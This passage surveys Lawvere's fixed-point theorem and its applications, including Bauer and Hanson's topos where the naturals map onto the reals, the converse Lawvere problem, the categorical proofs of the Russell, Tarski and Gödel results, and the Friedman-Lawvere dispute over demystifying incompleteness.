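In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2026) construct a more surprising example, a topos in which the natural numbers map onto the real numbers. Every topos has an internal logic, in which ordinary mathematical statements become statements about its objects and morphisms. Intuitionistic proofs are valid in this logic, but proofs that use excluded middle or the axiom of choice may not be.

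The construction starts from a sequence μ of numbers in [0,1] that Joseph Miller discovered. A program can consult μ only through a binary encoding of its terms, and one sequence can have several encodings, just as 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number in binary. If the nth program computes the same number in [0,1] from every encoding of μ, that number is μ(n). Cantor's method computes a number that is not in the sequence, but the number depends on the encoding. In Bauer and Hanson's topos, a real number has to be computable by one program that gives the same number from every encoding, so μ lists all the real numbers in [0,1].

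Two familiar proofs that the reals are uncountable fail in this topos. The diagonal argument on binary digits shows only that the set of binary sequences is uncountable. This is still true in the topos, but the claim that every real number has a binary expansion is not provable in intuitionistic logic. Cantor's earlier proof builds a nested sequence of intervals, each avoiding one more number on the list. When both available intervals avoid the next number, choosing between them requires excluded middle or a form of the axiom of choice, and neither principle holds in the topos.

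To apply Lawvere's theorem, the list must contain sequences. Bauer and Hanson show how to convert a program for a sequence in [0,1] into programs for its terms, whose numbers give the terms' places in μ. This yields a surjection from ℕ to [0,1]^ℕ. By Lawvere's theorem, with A = ℕ and Y = [0,1], every map from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. The same holds for the n-dimensional cube [0,1]^n, because a sequence of points in the cube can be written as a single sequence of numbers in [0,1].

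This is a form of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a closed ball to itself has a fixed point. The version in the topos does not assume continuity. Bauer and Hanson show that no function on the reals in the topos has a jump, but they leave open whether every such function is continuous. Their argument does not prove Brouwer's theorem for the ordinary real line, because ℕ does not map onto the ordinary interval [0,1].

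An epimorphism from ℕ is enough here, though it was not enough for the circle, because a morphism in a topos is an epimorphism exactly when the internal logic makes it surjective. In the category of spaces, e was an epimorphism only because its image was dense. In the topos, the sentence "every sequence in [0,1] is on the list" is true in the internal logic. Bauer and Hanson apply the theorem inside this logic, so its conclusion, that every map from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, also holds in the internal logic. In their topos, ℕ maps onto the circle but still not onto the sequences of points on the circle, because nontrivial rotations have no fixed points.

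### Does the fixed point property imply a complete list?

Lawvere's theorem says that if some object A has a weakly point-surjective morphism to Y^A, then Y has the fixed point property. The converse is false for finite ordered sets with monotone (order-preserving) maps. Let Y be {0 ≤ 1}. It has three monotone maps to itself, the identity and the two constant maps, and each has a fixed point. If A has n elements, we can arrange them in a line that respects the order of A. For each k from 0 to n, sending the last k elements to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a different monotone map from A to Y. That makes at least n+1 maps, but a morphism from A to Y^A can list at most n, one for each element of A.

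For an infinite ordered set A, counting is not enough to rule out a monotone map from A onto its upward-closed subsets, which correspond to the monotone maps from A to {0 ≤ 1}. The natural numbers, for example, have only countably many upward-closed subsets: the empty set and the sets {k, k+1, …}. Still, no monotone map from ℕ reaches them all, because a growing sequence of these sets can grow only finitely many times after its first non-empty one. Trimble, in *Cantor's theorem for posets*, proves that no ordered set, finite or infinite, has a monotone map onto its upward-closed subsets. The proof is a diagonal argument valid in any topos, but it doesn't use Lawvere's theorem, which cannot rule out such a map because every monotone map on {0 ≤ 1} has a fixed point. Trimble was responding to Noson Yanofsky's suggestion that Lawvere's theorem might imply the Knaster–Tarski theorem, by which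 every monotone map on a complete lattice has a fixed point.

The answer for {0 ≤ 1} changes when the maps are continuous. Let r send the empty set in D to 0 and every other set to 1, and let s send 0 to the empty set and 1 to {0}. Both maps are continuous and r∘s is the identity, so {0 ≤ 1} is a retract of D. For any continuous q from D to {0 ≤ 1}, some a in D describes s∘q, meaning that a·b = s(q(b)) for every b. Applying r gives r(a·b) = q(b), so D lists all the continuous maps from D to {0 ≤ 1}.

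Jorge Soto-Andrade and Francisco Varela conjectured in 1984 that any structure with the fixed point property is a retract of a larger one that, like D, can represent all its own endomorphisms. They proved this for chain-complete ordered sets with continuous maps. Higuchi notes that a general version has to specify which larger structures and retractions count.

In 2017, Scott Garrabrant asked whether there is a topological space A with a continuous surjection from A to [0,1]^A, where [0,1] has its usual topology. The question came from research on AI agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In that research, A was a space of agents, each choosing between two actions with a probability that depends continuously on which agent it observes. A positive answer would have made the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem a direct consequence of Lawvere's theorem.

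Some cases are easy to exclude. If A is compact and Hausdorff, a continuous surjection from A to [0,1]^A would make [0,1]^A compact, which is false when A is infinite; a finite A has too few points. For any A, the surjection also cannot have a continuous inverse, because Lawvere's construction would then give each continuous map from [0,1] to itself a fixed point that varied continuously with the map. This is impossible for the maps that add a number c to y and cut off the result at 0 and 1. Their only fixed point is 1 when c is positive and 0 when c is negative, so it has to jump as c passes through 0.

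In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) states the theorem that, in standard set theory with the axiom of choice, no topological space A has both an exponential topology on [0,1]^A (one that makes currying work) and a continuous surjection from A to [0,1]^A. The theorem does not cover spaces A for which [0,1]^A has no exponential topology.

However, the short proof appears to have a gap. It assumes that a surjection exists and builds a restricted collection of real numbers, closed under computation, in which some continuous map f from [0,1] to itself should have no fixed point. For this map, McCallum relies on a construction in Stephen Simpson's *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, but that kind of construction works on a square, not on an interval. If f has no rational fixed point, then f(x) is strictly above or below x at every rational x, so repeated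 bisection computes a fixed point, which the collection would therefore contain. McCallum's conclusion may still be true, but this argument does not establish it. Higuchi's survey, which covers the literature up to October 2026, describes the result without reproducing its proof and mentions no later answer.

A related question about computability has a positive answer. Sam Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* concerns randomised programs that can consult a shared oracle about one another's output probabilities. The oracle reports whether a probability is above or below a given threshold, and may answer at random when the two are equal. Eisenstat shows that a single program of this kind can reproduce the behaviour of any other. Given the right index, it has the same output probabilities as the other program on every input. Swapping the outputs 0 and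 1 on the diagonal leads to no contradiction, because a program that outputs each with equal probability is unchanged by the swap.

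## How does the paper reach Russell, Tarski and Gödel?

Lawvere applies the negative form of the theorem to logic. In each case, negation is the map without a fixed point, so some table cannot be complete.

Russell's paradox needs the least preparation. Let A be the universe of all sets, and let the table be membership, a map from A×A to 2 whose value at (a, x) is true when a belongs to x. Applying negation to the diagonal gives the property of not belonging to itself. Suppose the sets with this property were exactly the members of some set r. Then every a would belong to r exactly when it does not belong to itself, and taking a = r gives a contradiction. The argument does not use 2^A, the object of all subsets of the universe, so Theorem 2.2, which assumes only products, is enough.

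Higuchi traces the contradiction to unrestricted comprehension, the principle that every property determines a set. Standard set theory replaces this principle with the weaker axiom of separation. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003), compares r with the village barber who shaves exactly those who do not shave themselves. People readily accept that no such village exists, but they find it more disturbing that a collection of sets might not be a set.

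Yanofsky restates the theorem for readers who don't know category theory and applies it to many more paradoxes. In Grelling's paradox, the table shows which adjectives describe which. "Polysyllabic" describes itself and "monosyllabic" does not, and the reversed diagonal is the property of not describing oneself, which no adjective can express consistently. The liar paradox ("this sentence is false") persists even with a third truth value for meaningless sentences, a common answer to it, because the map that sends true to false, and both false and meaningless to true, also has no fixed point. Yanofsky also covers the halting problem and a theorem of Baker, Gill and Solovay about the complexity classes P and NP.

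Richard's paradox fits less well. It starts with a list of the English phrases that describe real numbers between 0 and 1, and defines a number whose nth digit is nine minus the nth digit of the nth number described. No phrase on the list describes this number, yet its definition seems to be an English phrase that does. Yanofsky leaves the paradox unresolved. The difficulty is that a formal theory has exact rules for what counts as a formula, but English has no exact rule for what counts as a description.

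### Formulas as morphisms

To apply Theorem 2.2 to a formal theory, Lawvere turns the theory into a category with finite products, its Lindenbaum category. He starts from two objects, A for the things the theory is about and 2 for truth values. In a theory of arithmetic, the morphisms include these:

| Morphism | In the theory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → A | a term without variables (a constant) | 2 + 2 |
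| A×A → A | a term with two variables | u + v |
| A → 2 | a formula with one free variable | v is even |
| 1 → 2 | a sentence | 2 + 2 is even |

Two terms are the same morphism if the theory proves them equal, and two formulas are the same morphism if it proves them equivalent. Composition is substitution, so φ∘a is the sentence φ(a).

All the provable sentences therefore form a single point of 2, called true. The refutable sentences, those whose negations are provable, form another point, called false. If the theory neither proves nor refutes some sentence, 2 has further points, so a consistent theory is complete exactly when true and false are the only points of 2.

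Negation is a morphism from 2 to 2. A fixed point of negation would be a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to its own negation, which would make the theory inconsistent. So in a consistent theory negation has no fixed point, even among the undecided sentences. Lawvere needs no other logical operation on 2 and uses no quantifiers.

### Satisfaction and truth

A number satisfies a formula if the formula holds of it. Lawvere calls satisfaction definable in a theory if there is a formula sat: A×A → 2 such that every φ: A → 2 has a constant c with

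sat(a, c) = φ(a) for every constant a.

Equality here means provable equivalence, and one can think of c as a code number for φ. The definability of satisfaction is condition (a) of Theorem 2.2, with 2 in place of Y, and negation meets condition (b) if the theory is consistent. The two conditions cannot both hold, so a consistent theory cannot define satisfaction (**Corollary 3.1**). If c is the code for the formula "not sat(v, v)", then sat(c, c) is equivalent to its own negation, which contradicts consistency.

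The corollary does not require the theory to contain arithmetic or the codes to come from a numbering. Russell's paradox is another instance of it. If a set theory had, for every formula φ, a constant c with "a belongs to c" equivalent to φ(a), then membership would define satisfaction and the theory would be inconsistent.

Tarski's theorem is about the truth of whole sentences, so Lawvere needs a way to get from a formula and a number to a sentence. He assumes a relation Γ between constants and sentences, where dΓσ means that d is a code of σ, and then states two conditions.

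1. Substitution is definable: there is a term subst: A×A → A such that every φ: A → 2 has a constant c for which subst(a, c) is a code of φ(a), for every constant a.
2. Truth is definable: there is a formula Truth: A → 2 such that Truth(d) = σ whenever d is a code of σ.

Suppose "v is even" has code 50 and "6 is even" has code 900. Then subst(6, 50) = 900, and Truth(900) must be provably equivalent to "6 is even".

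A consistent theory cannot meet both conditions for the same Γ (**Theorem 3.2**). If it did, we could define sat(a, c) as Truth(subst(a, c)). By condition 1, subst(a, c) is a code of φ(a), so by condition 2, Truth(subst(a, c)) is equivalent to φ(a). Satisfaction would then be definable, contradicting Corollary 3.1.

The argument produces a version of the liar paradox. Let c be the code of "not Truth(subst(v, v))", and let d = subst(c, c). Then d is a code of the sentence "not Truth(d)". By condition 2, Truth(d) is equivalent to that sentence, and so to its own negation.

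### Provability

A theory that cannot define truth may still be able to define provability. Lawvere's third condition is about this.

3. Provability is representable: there is a formula Pr: A → 2 such that, whenever d is a code of σ, the theory proves Pr(d) exactly when it proves σ.

By Theorem 3.3, a consistent theory that meets conditions 1 and 3 is incomplete. Suppose it were complete, and let d be a code of a sentence σ. If σ is provable, then so is Pr(d). If σ is not provable, then neither is Pr(d), and by completeness both are refutable. In either case Pr(d) = σ, so Pr defines truth, contradicting Theorem 3.2.

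The proof also gives a specific undecided sentence. Replacing Truth with Pr in the liar sentence gives a sentence G, with code d, where G is "not Pr(d)". If the theory proved G, it would also prove Pr(d), by condition 3. If it refuted G, it would prove Pr(d) and therefore G. So a consistent theory can neither prove nor refute G.

Condition 3 requires more than consistency. A theory that proves "σ is provable" must also prove σ, and some consistent theories do not. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new theory is too, because by Gödel's second theorem Peano arithmetic cannot refute the axiom. The new theory then proves that it can prove 0 = 1, but it doesn't prove 0 = 1.

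Higuchi separates the two assumptions in the usual proof. Consistency is enough to show that the theory does not prove G. To show that it does not refute G, Higuchi assumes that the theory is Σ₁-sound, meaning that whenever it proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, such a number does exist. If such a theory proves "σ is provable", then a proof of σ exists, so condition 3 holds.

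Rosser's version of the theorem assumes only consistency and uses a different formula, which Yanofsky gives in negated form. Let R(x) be "some proof of x comes before every proof of its negation". If a consistent theory proves σ, it also proves R(d), because only finitely many earlier proofs need to be checked. If it refutes σ, it likewise refutes R(d). A complete theory proves or refutes every σ, so R meets condition 3 and the proof of Theorem 3.3 applies.

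### The work left to arithmetic

Lawvere takes conditions 1 and 3 as hypotheses. He remarks that theories can often meet the assumptions behind Theorem 3.2, but he doesn't prove that arithmetic does. To prove this, one must first give every formula and every formal proof a code number. Substitution then becomes a function on numbers, and the theory must prove the right output for each pair of inputs.

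Condition 1 also requires a term that expresses this function, and Peano arithmetic has no such term if its only symbols are 0, successor, addition and multiplication. One solution is to add a symbol for each function of this kind. Ikeda (2026) notes in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* that these additions are conservative, meaning they yield no new theorems in the old language. Higuchi instead uses a formula D(x, y) to express "putting the number x into the formula with code x gives the sentence with code y". For each number n, the theory proves that D(n, y) holds exactly when y is the code of the resulting sentence. Higuchi takes this as a standard fact about arithmetic and counts it as part of the application, not of Lawvere's theorem.

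For condition 3, one has to show that a machine can check whether p codes a proof of the sentence with code x, and that the theory proves every correct result of such a check. Pr(x) is then the formula "there is a p that codes a proof of the sentence with code x". nLab's *incompleteness theorem* treats this encoding of provability as the technical core of Gödel's work and the diagonal argument as the familiar part. Trimble's *Hyperdoctrine version of Gödel incompleteness* states the facts about codes in two lemmas.

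Richard Williamson (2015), on nLab's discussion forum, called categorical proofs of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem incomplete because they skip the construction of the Gödel numbering. Williamson agreed that the ordinary construction would fill the gap, but also wanted a categorical account of coding.

### Codes for equivalent sentences

Coding does not fit easily into the Lindenbaum category. The sentences "0 = 0" and "1 = 1" are provably equivalent, so they are the same morphism, but they have different codes. Let E(x) be "x is the code of '0 = 0'". Then E is true of the code of "0 = 0" and false of the code of "1 = 1". Higuchi uses an example of this kind to show that the rule taking a sentence σ to E(code of σ) can give different results for equivalent sentences. The rule therefore does not define a morphism from 2 to 2.

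The objection affects Yanofsky's proof of the diagonal lemma, by which every formula E(x) has a sentence σ provably equivalent to E(code of σ). Yanofsky treats the rule taking σ to E(code of σ) as a map on classes of equivalent sentences and finds a fixed point. The lemma is true, and Trimble's proof avoids the difficulty by giving codes to individual formulas and passing to classes only after the substitution.

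This objection does not apply to Lawvere's results. The only map whose fixed points he considers is negation, which does respect provable equivalence. And Γ is a relation, not a function, so one morphism σ can have many codes, one for each sentence in its class. Condition 2 requires Truth(d) = σ for every such code d. This is coherent because each code belongs to one sentence and each sentence to one class. Problems arise only when one tries to assign a single code to each class.

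Condition 1 alone also yields the diagonal lemma, which Lawvere doesn't state. Given E, let c be the code of the formula "E(subst(v, v))", and let d = subst(c, c). Then d is a code of the sentence E(d). The proof follows the same steps as that of the fixed-point theorem, but the result relates a sentence to one of its codes, so it is not a fixed point of a morphism from 2 to 2.

Yanofsky uses the lemma to explain an example of Rohit Parikh's, in which E(x) is "x has no proof shorter than n symbols". In a consistent theory, the resulting sentence has no proof that short. But the theory can prove it by checking every shorter proof, and however large n is, there is a fairly short proof that the sentence is provable.

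### Programs that use their own text

Computer programs raise the same issue, since two programs with different texts can behave identically. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, uses this distinction between text and behavior to separate two theorems of Stephen Kleene. The first recursion theorem concerns computable operations that take one computable function to another and depend only on how the input function behaves. Every such operation leaves some function fixed. Kavvos shows that Lawvere's argument proves this, but unlike Kleene's, it does not show that the fixed point is the least one.

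The second recursion theorem allows an operation to depend on a program's text. For any computable f(e, y), there is a program with text e whose output on input y is f(e, y). If f(e, y) = e, the program outputs its own text. Lawvere's theorem does not cover such operations, because a morphism from Y to Y must give equal results for equal points. Kavvos therefore adds an object QY of codes for the points of Y and proves a version in which every t: QY → Y has a point y equal to t(code of y). For sentences with Gödel numbers, this is the diagonal lemma. The construction requires a variant of categories in which equal morphisms may have different codes.

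Ikeda keeps ordinary categories and adds codes to a fibration, which attaches a category of predicates to each object, as a hyperdoctrine does. Predicates and morphisms both have codes. One morphism carries out substitution on codes, and another takes a code to the code of that code. The second is necessary because putting the code of φ into φ means substituting a term that names the code, and this term has its own code. From these assumptions Ikeda proves a fixed-point theorem that includes the diagonal lemma and a form of Kleene's second theorem. Ikeda thinks Lawvere's theorem works well for negative results such as Tarski's but does not seem to produce fixed points of this positive kind.

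### Gödel's second theorem

Theorem 3.3 is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, written "not Pr(code of 0 = 1)". The second theorem doesn't follow from Lawvere's conditions. Suppose Pr meets condition 3 for a consistent theory of arithmetic, and let Pr′(x) be "Pr(x), and x is not the code of 0 = 1". Then Pr′ also meets condition 3, since the theory does not prove 0 = 1. But the theory easily proves "not Pr′(code of 0 = 1)".

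The usual proof of the second theorem assumes three facts about Pr, known as the derivability conditions:

- If the theory proves σ, it proves that σ is provable.
- The theory proves that if σ and "σ implies τ" are both provable, then so is τ.
- The theory proves that if σ is provable, then it is provable that σ is provable.

Pr′ fails the second of these. With the diagonal lemma, the three conditions imply Löb's theorem, by which a theory that proves "if σ is provable, then σ" also proves σ. Taking 0 = 1 for σ gives Gödel's second theorem. Ikeda observes that the standard proof of Löb's theorem uses the diagonal construction twice, first to obtain the diagonal lemma and then to derive the theorem from it.

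In an appendix to the 2006 reprint, Lawvere says he realized soon after publication that he did not need Γ. He needs only a formula sat such that every φ has a constant c with sat(a, c) = φ(a) whenever both sides are provable or refutable. In a complete theory, every sentence is provable or refutable, so sat would define satisfaction, contradicting Corollary 3.1. This version requires only that a suitable c exists and does not use a numbering. Lawvere adds that an extension to Gödel's second theorem may need a specific relation between formulas and their numbers.

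André Joyal announced a categorical proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in the 1970s but never published it. The proof uses categories called arithmetic universes, which contain models of their own theory. Sridhar Ramesh developed a framework from the same idea in a 2023 dissertation. Ikeda's thesis simplifies that framework and proves Löb's theorem in it.

### The dispute over demystification

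In the 2006 commentary, Lawvere wrote that he had originally aimed to "demystify" the theorems of Gödel and Tarski by deriving them from "some very simple algebra". He objected to calling Gödel's theorem the most significant result of the twentieth century, and suspected that the publicity around it served an effort to replace science with belief.

In *Friedman/Lawvere/McLarty*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the logician Harvey Friedman (2016) replied that Lawvere had cut the "fat" from Gödel's theorems and kept a diagonal argument that goes back to Cantor. From the standpoint of traditional foundations, Friedman argued, the fat is the core of Gödel's results and the diagonal argument is the trivial part. Friedman had been Lawvere's colleague at Buffalo for five years, and thought that Lawvere saw theories such as Peano arithmetic as technical constructions that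 do not credibly model serious mathematical reasoning. That view would give Lawvere little reason to care what such theories cannot prove.

Friedman is right about where most of the work lies. The diagonal step takes a few lines, while proving conditions 1 and 3 requires a detailed study of arithmetic. But Lawvere's proofs show which facts about arithmetic Gödel's first theorem uses, and Tarski's theorem needs fewer of them. The simple algebra explains why no theory that meets all of these conditions can be both consistent and complete, but not how arithmetic meets them, which was Gödel's discovery.

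Friedman's post also quotes the philosopher of mathematics Colin McLarty, who says Lawvere agreed with the model theorist Angus Macintyre that the mass media had popularized Gödel's theorem badly. In his account, both also believed that incompleteness distracts attention from important work in logic, including large parts of model theory that succeed by avoiding the structures where it arises. Friedman answered that the media cover Gödel, like Einstein and Darwin, because the results interest people far outside the field. He also predicted that incompleteness would turn up even in structures as simple as the ordering of the rational numbers.
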